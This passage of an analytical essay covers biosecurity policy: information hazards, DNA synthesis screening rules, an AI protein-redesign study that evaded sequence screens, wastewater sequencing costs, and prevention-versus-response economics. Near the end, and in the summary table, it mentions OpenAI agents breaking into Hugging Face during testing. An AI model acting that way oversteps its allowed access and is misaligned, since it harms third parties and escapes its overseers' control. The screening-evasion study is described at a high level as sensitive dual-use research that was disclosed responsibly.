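In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a virus's genome. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, and an attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many public facts are dangerous.

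Editors can remove data from a paper but can do much less about an idea that newspapers have already reported, as they had with H5N1 before the board made its recommendation. A public argument about what to censor also draws attention to the paper. Withholding information therefore works best when researchers and funders agree on it early and quietly.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a way to decide whether withholding is worthwhile. They wrote it for AI researchers but drew on biology and computer security. They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which depends on five things:

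1. whether attackers already have the knowledge or would soon find it themselves

2. how well each side can understand and apply it

3. how much effort defenders will put into finding a solution

4. whether a good solution exists

5. how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it

Defenders can often fix a software flaw once it is disclosed. Microsoft could repair the flaw behind EternalBlue, and the fix cost almost nothing to copy, though installing it everywhere took years. A new vaccine takes much longer to develop, and health services have to make it and give it to people one at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against assuming that the openness of computer security suits other fields.

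The case for publishing the H5N1 details looks weaker on this test than many flu researchers suggested. The details could help surveillance only where laboratories were already analysing samples from sick birds and people and somebody would act on a warning. But the board's compromise was also weak, because it relied on a system for sharing the details confidentially, and no such system existed.

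Withdrawing the influenza or horsepox papers now would achieve almost nothing, but governments can still influence later research. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research. The head of the National Institutes of Health wrote that some research is "too risky to pursue", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Refusing to fund an experiment avoids a later dispute over whether to publish it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposes restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could be especially useful for misusing AI, with regular reviews to keep the limits from spreading to ordinary science.

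### Checking DNA orders

Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine builds to a customer's specification. Researchers order it online for work on vaccines, crops and much else. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* explains that these orders are a good place to look for misuse because each one shows the supplier what is being ordered and who is ordering it. The developer of a downloaded AI model doesn't learn who is using it or for what. A DNA supplier can also refuse an order before shipping anything dangerous, so it can prevent misuse as well as detect it.

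Software first compares the DNA order with known sequences of concern, meaning those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer's identity, employer and reason for ordering. They then ship the order, ask more questions or refuse it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a division of work in which suppliers are expected to spot suspicious orders and governments are expected to find out whether a criminal is behind them.

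Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s. Large suppliers then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promised to check both sequences and customers, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The US government published its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

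Screening coverage is still patchy. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is higher than this suggests, because the biggest suppliers tend to screen and some smaller ones may do so without advertising it. For example, China has no national guidance, but major Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the consortium.

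But consortium membership doesn't guarantee good screening. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which nearly all the suppliers, including most of the members involved, sent material to a made-up customer they should have questioned. Careful suppliers also have higher costs and slower deliveries than careless competitors, which helps explain why large American suppliers have asked Congress to make screening compulsory for everyone.

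By 2030, the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants public information about screening to leave criminals unsure which suppliers are lax, which applies Bostrom's worry to screening itself. IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working on any of this full-time.

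### The rules in late 2026

| Place | State of the rules | Who has to follow them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, if the law passes |

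The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set screening standards and verify that the organisations doing the screening meet them. Suppliers must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Investigators could search these records after an attack, which makes them useful for response as well as prevention.

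*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that under the policy a researcher who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and that the violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. That is a large gap, since *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to screen.

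Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) supports the first. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that American buyers make 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide. It argues that rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.

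The European proposal is broader than the American policy and would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* aims to reduce misuse without hindering legitimate work, but a British supplier can ignore it without penalty. In most countries, a supplier's main legal risk is being punished under export controls, which happens only if regulators discover that it sent dangerous material abroad without a licence.

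Stricter rules could also have drawbacks. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might use regulation to keep competitors out. Zakaria and colleagues worry that suppliers in poorer countries will give up if governments demand the most advanced checks from the start, and suggest starting with simple ones and cheap or subsidised software. That seems sensible where the alternative is no screening, but it wouldn't justify leaving large suppliers in rich countries at the basic level.

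### A flaw that screeners fixed before they announced it

Screening software checks DNA orders for similarity to known sequences, but AI can now design proteins that differ from natural ones and might still do the same thing. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to redesign a known toxin on a computer, then tested the redesigned versions against the screening used by four DNA suppliers. Nearly all the versions passed, according to The Tech (2025). When they took their paper to a workshop, a White House biosecurity official advised them not to distribute it.

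Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues treated their finding like an unpatched software flaw, keeping it confidential during the ten months they spent working on a fix with screening companies, suppliers and governments. They published the results in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the discovery, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

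The full study used freely available design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one screening tool flagged about 23% of them before the repair, and that the tools flagged 72% on average afterwards. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for one tool and the second is an average. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports a much better result, with only about 3% escaping among the variants the researchers thought most likely to work. Those variants matter more than the ones that would probably do nothing.

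The study was done entirely on computers. Nobody made the redesigned proteins, so it doesn't show how many would have been harmful. Later work is mostly reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the repaired tools held up well in harder tests. They also cite laboratory experiments with harmless proteins, which suggest that current design software may struggle to produce a protein that both works and escapes detection. They expect better design software to defeat this kind of screening eventually. Several of them work for companies that sell DNA or screening tools, so an independent test of the repairs would be useful.

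On Shevlane and Dafoe's last point, this repair had a big advantage over the one for EternalBlue, because a few makers of screening software could protect every supplier that used their software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the repair as adopted globally, but it doesn't help suppliers that don't screen orders.

The researchers still had to decide how much to publish. Some of the people they consulted wanted everything published so that others could check and extend the work, while some wanted to withhold the risky parts. The team published the paper but placed its sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva. Applicants give their identity, employer and purpose, a committee of experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before receiving anything. The material is divided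 into tiers by how dangerous it could be. It can be released once the risk has fallen, and an endowment funds the arrangement.

This is close to what the American board wanted for the H5N1 papers in 2012, when no such system existed. An approved researcher could still leak the files, as somebody did with LLaMA. The design software was already public, so a skilled team could repeat some of the work without requesting access. The restriction delays less skilled people, and that delay is worthwhile as long as suppliers keep improving their screening in the meantime.

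Not every biological safeguard can be repaired this quickly. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that assessing an AI model's biological risks can take weeks or months, and it recommends early access for people who could use the warning to strengthen a safeguard. This approach suited DNA screening because the safeguard was software.

### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

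A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA in-house. If these machines become cheap and capable enough, people will send fewer orders to outside suppliers, and the chokepoint could gradually disappear. On this view, governments are building an expensive screening system run by companies that customers will soon stop needing.

Supporters of screening reply that jobs can also be screened at the machine. The new American policy requires machines sold to federally funded laboratories to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. The EU's proposal would also require screening on benchtop machines. A manufacturer that has to approve each job keeps some control after the sale. But the buyer has the machine in his own building, so this check will probably be weaker than one by a company that hasn't yet shipped the DNA.

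The policy also came too late to cover machines already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out this gap, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report from *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for the large amount of work it must do quickly.

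Old benchtop synthesizers wear out, so the gap in screening could shrink if manufacturers build checks into every new machine, including those they sell to private buyers. The gap will grow if unrestricted machines keep selling and improving for another ten years. The objection that benchtop machines bypass screening is therefore a better argument for regulating them soon than for giving up on screening, especially as most laboratories still find it convenient to order DNA from a supplier.

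Gronvall supports screening but calls it only one measure among many, partly because synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Those measures, along with detecting outbreaks early, would still work if an attacker never placed an order that anyone could screen.

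## Watching for outbreaks when an attack cannot be ruled out

DNA suppliers can stop some attempts to make a biological weapon, but governments also have to plan for those that get past them. AI has made this planning more urgent. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

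### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) sets out one of the fullest plans for dealing with such an attack. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded SecureBio, which now runs some of the surveillance he called for, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. When he wrote, nobody had credibly identified a virus that would start a new pandemic if released. He feared that once a researcher found one and published its genome, thousands of trained people could make it.

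Delay means keeping that knowledge and the materials out of reach for as long as possible. Esvelt proposed a treaty against experiments that identify such viruses, insurance and liability rules that would make those responsible pay for a catastrophe, and compulsory screening of DNA orders. Detection means finding a new pathogen while few people have it. Defence means stopping people from catching it, mainly with protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, because Esvelt expects vaccines to arrive too late.

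The threat of punishment can deter governments and, to some extent, extremists who want concessions, but it doesn't deter someone whose aim is mass death. Esvelt thinks only the prospect of failure would deter such a person, so defences that are strong and well publicised could also prevent some attacks.

Delay is not enough by itself because skills spread. Esvelt cites research in which a typical advance in biotechnology took one year to reach other laboratories, five to reach people with moderate skills and 12 or 13 to reach high-school students. Suppose a treaty holds back a dangerous discovery for five years. If governments use that time to build surveillance and stock protective equipment, an attack will kill far fewer people. Otherwise, they will face the same attack five years later, when more people can carry it out.

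### Finding a virus without choosing it first

Most laboratory tests detect one known pathogen. They are cheap and sensitive, but they can't detect a virus nobody has thought to test for, and they can miss a known one that has changed. In February 2026, a widely used sewage test missed a measles case in a Wisconsin city. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Pray, Roguet and colleagues, 2026) reports that untargeted sequencing did find the virus in the city's sewage. The test's developers released a corrected version on 2 March. Officials already knew about the patient and were looking for an explanation, so this wasn't a blind trial of sequencing.

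Untargeted sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, reads whatever genetic material a sample contains. It has five steps:

1. Sample. Staff at a treatment plant collect sewage over 24 hours, or field workers take nasal swabs from volunteers and pool them.

2. Sequence. A laboratory breaks the genetic material into short fragments, and a machine reads the letters of each fragment. The result for one fragment is a "read".

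3. Compare. Software matches the reads against databases of known organisms. Viruses that infect people account for only a few reads in every million from sewage.

4. Flag. Software picks out reads that match a dangerous pathogen, show signs of genetic engineering or become more common week after week.

5. Confirm. Experts examine the flagged reads and check them with another test or against samples from patients.

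Flagged reads can arrive faster than experts can examine them. SecureBio (2026) now gives them first to AI models, which handle the clear cases and have cut the human workload by about 80%. Targeted tests are still useful after a discovery, because a laboratory that knows a new virus's genome can design a cheap test for it and map how far the virus has spread.

### How much of a city is infected before anyone notices

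The number of sequencing reads a laboratory can expect from a pathogen is the total number of reads multiplied by the pathogen's share of them, which depends on the level of infection. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this share for a week in which 1% of the population catches a given virus, by comparing sewage data from three American studies with local infection figures. For SARS-CoV-2, the estimates ranged from 0.38 to 240 reads per billion.

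The running total of reads from the virus depends on how many people have been infected so far. If N is the total number of reads a week and a laboratory needs T reads from the virus before it counts the virus as detected, the share of the city infected by then is 1% × T / (N × s). With a billion reads a week, a threshold of 100 reads and the highest estimate of s, this is 1% × 100 / 240, or about 0.42%, which is 4,200 people in a city of a million.

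The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates and for a common type of norovirus, a stomach bug. The costs are Grimm and colleagues' estimates for one site, again with a threshold of 100 reads.

| Virus and place of study | Expected reads per billion at 1% | City infected at detection, with a billion reads a week | Yearly cost to detect at 1% infected | Yearly cost to detect at 0.01% infected |
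|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV-2, northern California | 240 | 0.4% | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, southern California | 60 | 1.7% | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, Ohio | 0.38 | Never reaches 100 reads | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |
| Norovirus, northern California | 12,500 | 0.008% | $86,800 | $144,000 |
| Norovirus, southern California | 115,000 | 0.0009% | $52,200 | $141,000 |
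| Norovirus, Ohio | 83 | 1.2% | $141,000 | $5.91 million |

Norovirus is easier to find because it infects the gut and patients shed a lot of it into sewage. The differences between places are harder to explain. Stormwater may dilute the sewage, the virus may decay on its way to the plant, and laboratories prepare samples differently. Nobody would know the share for a new virus in advance, so a government that budgeted for the northern California figure could get a system that works as badly as Ohio's.

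Raising the pathogen's share of the reads can be much cheaper than buying more reads. Laboratories can do this with probes that pull selected viruses out of the sample before sequencing. In the two Californian studies, a set of probes for about 40 respiratory viruses cut the yearly cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 with 0.01% of the population infected to between $69,100 and $287,000. But Grimm and colleagues warn that the probes may make a system less sensitive to unexpected pathogens, which are the main reason for having it.

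Another option is to sample where bacteria obscure the virus less. McLaren (2026), in *New preprint*, explains that detection can depend more on this interference from other microbes than on whom a laboratory samples. In SecureBio's early results, human viruses made up a much larger fraction of the sequencing reads from aircraft toilets than of those from city sewage.

### Ten days from better sensitivity, twelve from faster work

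If cases double every three days, they grow tenfold in about ten days. Detecting a virus when 0.1% of people are infected therefore gives about ten days' more warning than detecting it at 1%, and detecting it at 0.01% gives another ten. The full 20 days would cost about $1.8 million a year more per site on the northern Californian figures and about $1 billion on the Ohio figures.

The virus also keeps spreading while the sample is in the laboratory. In *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing* (Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026), 19 days passed between collecting a sewage sample in the Chicago area and receiving the data. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow about eightyfold in that time. A virus that had infected 0.4% of the city's residents by the day of sampling could have infected a third of them by the time the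 data arrived.

SecureBio and its partners later got a measles result to health officials seven days after sampling, their fastest so far. They believe they could reduce this to five days and, with much more money, three. Cutting the delay from 19 days to seven saves 12 days, slightly more than a laboratory would gain by buying ten times as many reads. Faster processing should probably come first wherever samples still wait weeks for a machine.

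Swabs can give results even faster. IFP thinks laboratories could get them within 24 hours, compared with 48 hours for sewage. Swabs need fewer reads, so laboratories can use a faster sequencing machine that would be too expensive for sewage. According to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), sequencing on that type of machine costs about $300 per billion letters, compared with $3 on the type the team prefers for sewage.

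### Systems running in 2025 and 2026

CASPER, a coalition of American universities and other laboratories that includes SecureBio, is the largest untargeted sewage sequencing network that publishes its data. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples taken from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the country's population. Each sample yielded about a billion pairs of reads, 1.2 trillion pairs in total.

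CASPER's most striking detection came from a sewage plant near Chicago that serves over a million people, where 43 of more than 900 million reads came from measles virus. They matched the virus of a child who had fallen ill two days before the sampling, and health officials knew of no other case in the area. By comparison, in the most favourable SARS-CoV-2 study, it would take about 10,000 new infections in a city that size to produce 240 reads per billion. Measles may be easier to find in sewage than SARS-CoV-2, or the laboratory may have been lucky. By March 2026 CASPER had detected measles 21 times, but SecureBio acknowledges that it would need to count the cases it missed to know how sensitive the network is.

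The network has also had puzzling finds that turned out to be harmless. One was a strain of mumps used in vaccines outside the United States. It probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller, since the plant is downstream of an international airport. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, its software also flagged a genetically engineered virus, which the team traced to vaccine research at a site the network covers. This is encouraging evidence that the software can detect engineering, though one benign example doesn't show how often it would.

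Private donors pay for much of this. Coefficient Giving provides most of SecureBio's money, and Inkfish supports two of the university laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, has far more samples, from a sewage programme covering over 100 million people and from thousands of air travellers a week. But its funding was restricted to targeted tests, according to IFP, so it did not use untargeted sequencing on most of these samples.

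The president's 2026 budget proposed a Biothreat Radar Detection System at the CDC, and IFP wants it to centre on untargeted sequencing, funded at up to $100 million a year. Of this, $44 million would pay for swabs at 20 airports, which IFP expects would reveal a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Another $10 million would pay for sampling aircraft sewage at six airports, which would reveal the virus before 0.04% had caught it. Both percentages come from simulations and describe only travellers, who may catch a virus from abroad well before most people at home, but may catch one that starts at home well after the outbreak begins. The administration also proposed cutting the CDC's existing sewage monitoring programme from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

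Britain has focused more on hospital patients. *UK to create world first early warning system for pandemics* announces rapid sequencing at 30 NHS sites for people with severe respiratory infections, which helps doctors choose a treatment and also helps detect new diseases. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) also runs a pilot, mSCAPE, which uses untargeted sequencing data for public health surveillance. Its sewage work is at an earlier stage. Government Technology's *Wastewater monitoring to catch pandemic threats* reports a £1.3 million programme that builds on existing polio surveillance to assess whether laboratories could detect a wider range of viruses.

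Hospitals see an infection only after someone becomes seriously ill, so sampling sewage from aircraft could give Britain an earlier warning. In *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring*, Reddy, Tsui and colleagues (2026) simulated both methods for England and Wales. When a quarter to half of arriving aircraft were sampled in the simulations, first detection came 12.5 to 37.7 days sooner than through hospital testing. For a virus like SARS-CoV-2, it came 22 to 26 days sooner, when there were 22 to 43 times fewer cases. The researchers note that false detections remain a risk, but that a confirming test can greatly reduce it.

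Real airport programmes have given this idea some support. Friedman, Morfino and Ernst report in *Leveraging public–private partnerships to expand CDC’s Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance* that the CDC's traveller programme found two subvariants of Omicron, a fast-spreading form of SARS-CoV-2, six weeks before anyone reported them globally. *Swift Realisation of Wastewater-Based SARS-CoV-2 Surveillance for Aircraft and Airports* reports that sewage at airports in France, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Australia revealed Omicron at the same time as clinics did, or earlier.

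But all these programmes tracked a virus that laboratories already knew how to find. *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness* describes the evidence from aviation for other pathogens as limited. No untargeted system has yet been the first to discover a new human pandemic virus, so estimates of how early one would do so still come from models.

### Vaccines, respirators and cleaner air

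The G7's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of scientists sequencing a new pandemic virus. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months. Esvelt thinks even 100 days would be too slow. A hundred days after scientists sequenced Omicron in November 2021, it had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. Most governments had relaxed their restrictions by then, and people would probably be more careful with a deadlier virus, but a deliberate attack could start in several places at once.

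The table shows how much the public would have to slow the virus to keep total infections below 10% of the population until a vaccine arrives. It assumes steady exponential growth and a vaccine that reaches everyone 100 days after the alarm.

| Infected when the alarm comes | Days until 10% are infected, if cases double every 3 days | Doubling time needed to stay below 10% for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
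| 1% | 10 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 20 | 15 days |
| 0.01% | 30 | 10 days |

Even the best detection system in the table leaves 70 days before a vaccine is ready. Earlier detection helps because people need only milder measures during that gap. They would have to slow the doubling of infections about threefold if the alarm came at 0.01%, but tenfold if it came at 1%. The real task would be harder because factories can't supply everyone on the day a vaccine is ready.

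Protective equipment can fill some of this gap because it works against any airborne virus and governments can buy it in advance. Esvelt's priority is to keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare running, which he estimates would require equipment for roughly 10% of Americans. He wants comfortable respirators that supply filtered air through a battery-powered pump and protect even people who wear them badly. No affordable product met this standard when he wrote.

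Esvelt estimated that stockpiling respirators for one-seventh of the population would cost under $300 per person. If he meant per recipient, the American total would be at most about $15 billion. Governments would also have to replace worn-out parts and practise handing the equipment out within days of an alarm.

Cleaner indoor air can protect people before anyone raises an alarm. Better ventilation helps, but it is expensive to ventilate a building as well as an aircraft, which changes its air more than 20 times an hour. Esvelt is more hopeful about lamps that produce ultraviolet light at about 222 nanometres, which kills airborne microbes but barely penetrates skin or eyes. Early safety studies were reassuring but few, and nobody had shown how much the lamps reduce infections in real buildings.

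Employers might pay for such lamps to reduce sick leave. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the United States about $2,000 per worker in 2017. In 2022 the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if each worker has ten square metres. They would need to prevent at least half of these losses to cover their cost. Their price will probably have to fall a lot before many employers buy them without a subsidy.

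### Does biology favour the attacker?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, raised a broader objection in July 2026. Technology companies had signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, arguing that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and that biology may be the clearest example. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of such a defence.

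In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt predicts that if many people learn how to cause pandemics, everyone else will "not be able to do much to defend against them".

The best reply to Amodei is that defenders can do the slow work before an attack. Respirators and germicidal lamps don't need redesigning for each new virus, so they can be in place before one appears. Operation Warp Speed began only after COVID-19 was spreading, and the first doses still arrived within a year. Esvelt notes that scientists can now design a vaccine within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome. Most of the remaining time goes on testing, manufacturing and distribution, and governments can shorten all three by building factories and agreeing on trial plans in advance.

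An attacker with a model's advice, like one with a published method, may still lack the skills, equipment or DNA to use it. Amodei fears what future models may be able to do, and he says testing before release should settle the question. His critics have no better evidence that defenders will have the advantage.

These replies are convincing about what defenders could do, but they mostly accept Amodei's point about timing. If a model that could guide a novice appeared next year, most countries would have to rely on the respirators and other supplies they had already stockpiled. Until the proposed defences exist, there is a strong case for holding back such a model, even for someone who expects biology to favour defenders in the long run.

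The comparison with software also suggests that a short delay helps less in biology. With Mythos Preview, defenders had a head start of nearly five months on exploits, and Mozilla used its share of that time to fix hundreds of flaws. A health ministry could take five months just to choose a respirator and sign the contract. Holding back a dangerous biological model for a few months would achieve little unless governments had already begun programmes that the extra time could help them finish.

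### What an alarm is worth without a response

None of the sewage detections described above clearly stopped an outbreak. Near Chicago, officials were already dealing with the child's infection when the sequencing data arrived, and the data didn't change their response. In a second Wisconsin case, in February 2026, a targeted test found measles in sewage on the same day that officials learned of the patient. They warned the public and traced the patient's contacts, much as they probably would have without the sewage result, and found no further cases.

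An early alarm would still have some value in a country with no stockpile. Vaccine developers could start about three weeks sooner if aircraft sampling worked as well as it does in Reddy and colleagues' model. People could stay at home and hospitals could cancel routine operations. If the virus showed signs of engineering, the police could start looking for whoever made it. But a fast and visibly deadly virus would fill hospitals within weeks anyway, and much of the benefit of an early alarm would depend on having equipment ready to distribute.

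Detection matters more for a slow disease with few early symptoms. HIV spread for years before doctors recognised it, and Esvelt puts the death toll at 36 million. Detecting a similar virus early could give people years to develop tests, change their behaviour and perhaps find a treatment before most of the deaths occurred, even if nobody had prepared for that particular disease.

Someone also has to decide whether to act on a handful of unusual reads. OpenAI's staff let testing continue after receiving an alert two weeks before their agents broke into Hugging Face, and a health minister would have much stronger reasons to hesitate before closing airports. Governments could make this decision easier by agreeing beforehand on a series of steps. A first detection might trigger more sampling the same day, a confirmed match at a second site might lead officials to release respirators to hospitals,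 and only evidence of rapid spread would justify restrictions on the public. The early steps have to involve so little expense and disruption that officials will take them knowing that many alarms will be false.

Surveillance is a sensible early purchase because it is much cheaper than stockpiling respirators and also tracks flu, measles and other everyday infections. IFP proposes spending up to $100 million a year on it, less than 1% of the $15 billion that a respirator stockpile would cost the United States. The lower cost shouldn't lead governments to fund detection alone or put off buying respirators, which take longer to develop and manufacture and can't be ordered in the few weeks between an alarm and a full-blown epidemic.

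## When moving effort from prevention to detection pays

All eight cases involve a larger version of the choice between sewage surveillance and respirators, because money spent on prevention isn't available for detection or response. The table briefly answers the five questions for each case.

| Case | Can anyone recall it? | How fast does it spread? | Can anyone see misuse? | Can a response arrive in time? | Does any prevention still buy time? |
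|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked hacking tools | No | EternalBlue was public at once; cracked Cobalt Strike circulated for years | Yes, on victims' networks and criminals' servers | Often, but many owners patched late | Yes, warning software makers before the next leak |
| LLaMA's weights | No | Within days | Rarely, on private computers | Rarely | Only for later models |
| Mythos Preview and its open rivals | Access yes, rivals' weights no | Under five months to a near equal at building exploits | Attacks yes, but not which model helped | For well-staffed projects | Yes, until an equal was available |
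| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes, OpenAI could stop its agents | The models stayed with OpenAI | Yes, in logs | Too late to save some data | Yes, better isolation of tests |
| Downloadable language models | No | Millions of downloads a month | Where misuse touches somebody else's system | Sometimes | A little, through staged release |
| Image models | No | Millions of downloads a month | When people share the images | Often too late for the victim | Yes, filtered data in new models |
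| Published pathogen research | No | On publication | When someone orders DNA | Yes, before the supplier ships | Yes, DNA screening |
| Outbreaks | No | Cases can double in days | In sewage, swabs and patients | Only with supplies bought beforehand | Yes, before an attack |

The difference between these cases depends more on whether misuse has to pass through a third party than on whether anyone can recall what was released, which is almost never possible. A DNA supplier sees an order before shipping anything, while nobody else sees a picture made on a home computer until its maker shares it. The number of people who have to act also matters. Only a few organisations had to act against Cobalt Strike, while every Windows owner had to act against EternalBlue.

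### Lowering the chance of harm or its size

Economists have studied a similar choice in insurance. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker pointed out in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972) that people can spend money to make a loss less likely or smaller. A good lock makes a burglary less likely, while a sprinkler limits the damage from a fire.

The same reasoning applies to a dangerous model. Let p be the probability that it gets out, and L the harm to expect if it does. Spending x on prevention reduces p, and spending y on detection and response reduces L, so the expected loss is p(x) × L(y). One more dollar then brings a gain of:

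- −p′(x) × L(y) if it goes on prevention, where p′(x) is the change in probability per extra dollar
- −p(x) × L′(y) if it goes on response, where L′(y) is the change in harm per extra dollar

Both changes are reductions, so the minus signs turn them into gains. The next dollar should go wherever the gain is larger.

Suppose a leak would do $100 million of harm and has a 20% chance of happening. Spending another $1 million on security would cut the chance to 18%, which is worth 2% of $100 million, or $2 million. Spending it on response instead would cut the harm to $95 million, which is worth 20% of $5 million, or $1 million. The developer should spend the money on security because it prevents more expected harm.

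Once the model leaks, p is 1 for that model and no spending can change it, so p′ is 0 and further guarding is worth nothing. The same $1 million of response is now worth the full $5 million, five times as much as before, even though nobody has become better at responding. If the chance of a leak had been 2%, response would have become 50 times as valuable. An organisation that was confident in its security had good reason to buy little response beforehand, so it has the most to buy in a hurry if its security fails.

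The developer's next model has its own p and L, and L should include only the harm that model would add to what people can already do with the leaked one. If it would add $100 million in harm, cutting the risk by two percentage points is still worth $2 million. If it would add only $30 million, the same cut is worth $600,000, which is less than it costs. A company can therefore keep its security budget almost unchanged after a leak, provided it spends the money on protecting models that would add to what attackers can already do.

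### What delay is worth

Most capabilities spread gradually, although the calculation so far treats a capability as either contained or out. A restriction that is certain to fail eventually can still delay the people it is meant to stop. That delay is worth roughly its length multiplied by the rate at which defenders use the time to reduce the harm.

In about five months, open-source maintainers fixed between 202 and 421 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported through Project Glasswing, or 40 to 84 a month, depending on which of Anthropic's totals is right. Two more months at the same pace would have brought about 80 to 170 more fixes. Doubling the pace over the original five months would have brought another 202 to 421, two and a half times as many. Maintainers would have needed to work only 40% faster to match the fixes gained from two months of extra delay.

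Anthropic could also have paid for more help with fixing, whereas a longer delay depended on Z.ai, which decided when to publish GLM-5.3. The comparison is incomplete because nobody has published the cost of doubling the pace of fixing. It also counts every fix equally and leaves out the time users take to install them.

The benefit of a delay grows in proportion to how fast defenders work. If maintainers had already doubled their pace, two extra months would have allowed roughly 160 to 340 fixes instead of 80 to 170. Someone who wants longer restrictions therefore has a strong reason to want more people fixing software too. A five-month delay is worth almost nothing to a health ministry that has no defence programme to speed up.

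Delay reduces harm that accumulates steadily, even if defenders do nothing with the extra time. If fewer people can make abuse images for six months, fewer children become victims in that time. But a patient attacker can postpone a single large attack, so delay helps in that case only if the target is better prepared when the attack comes.

### Noticing misuse while there is still harm to avoid

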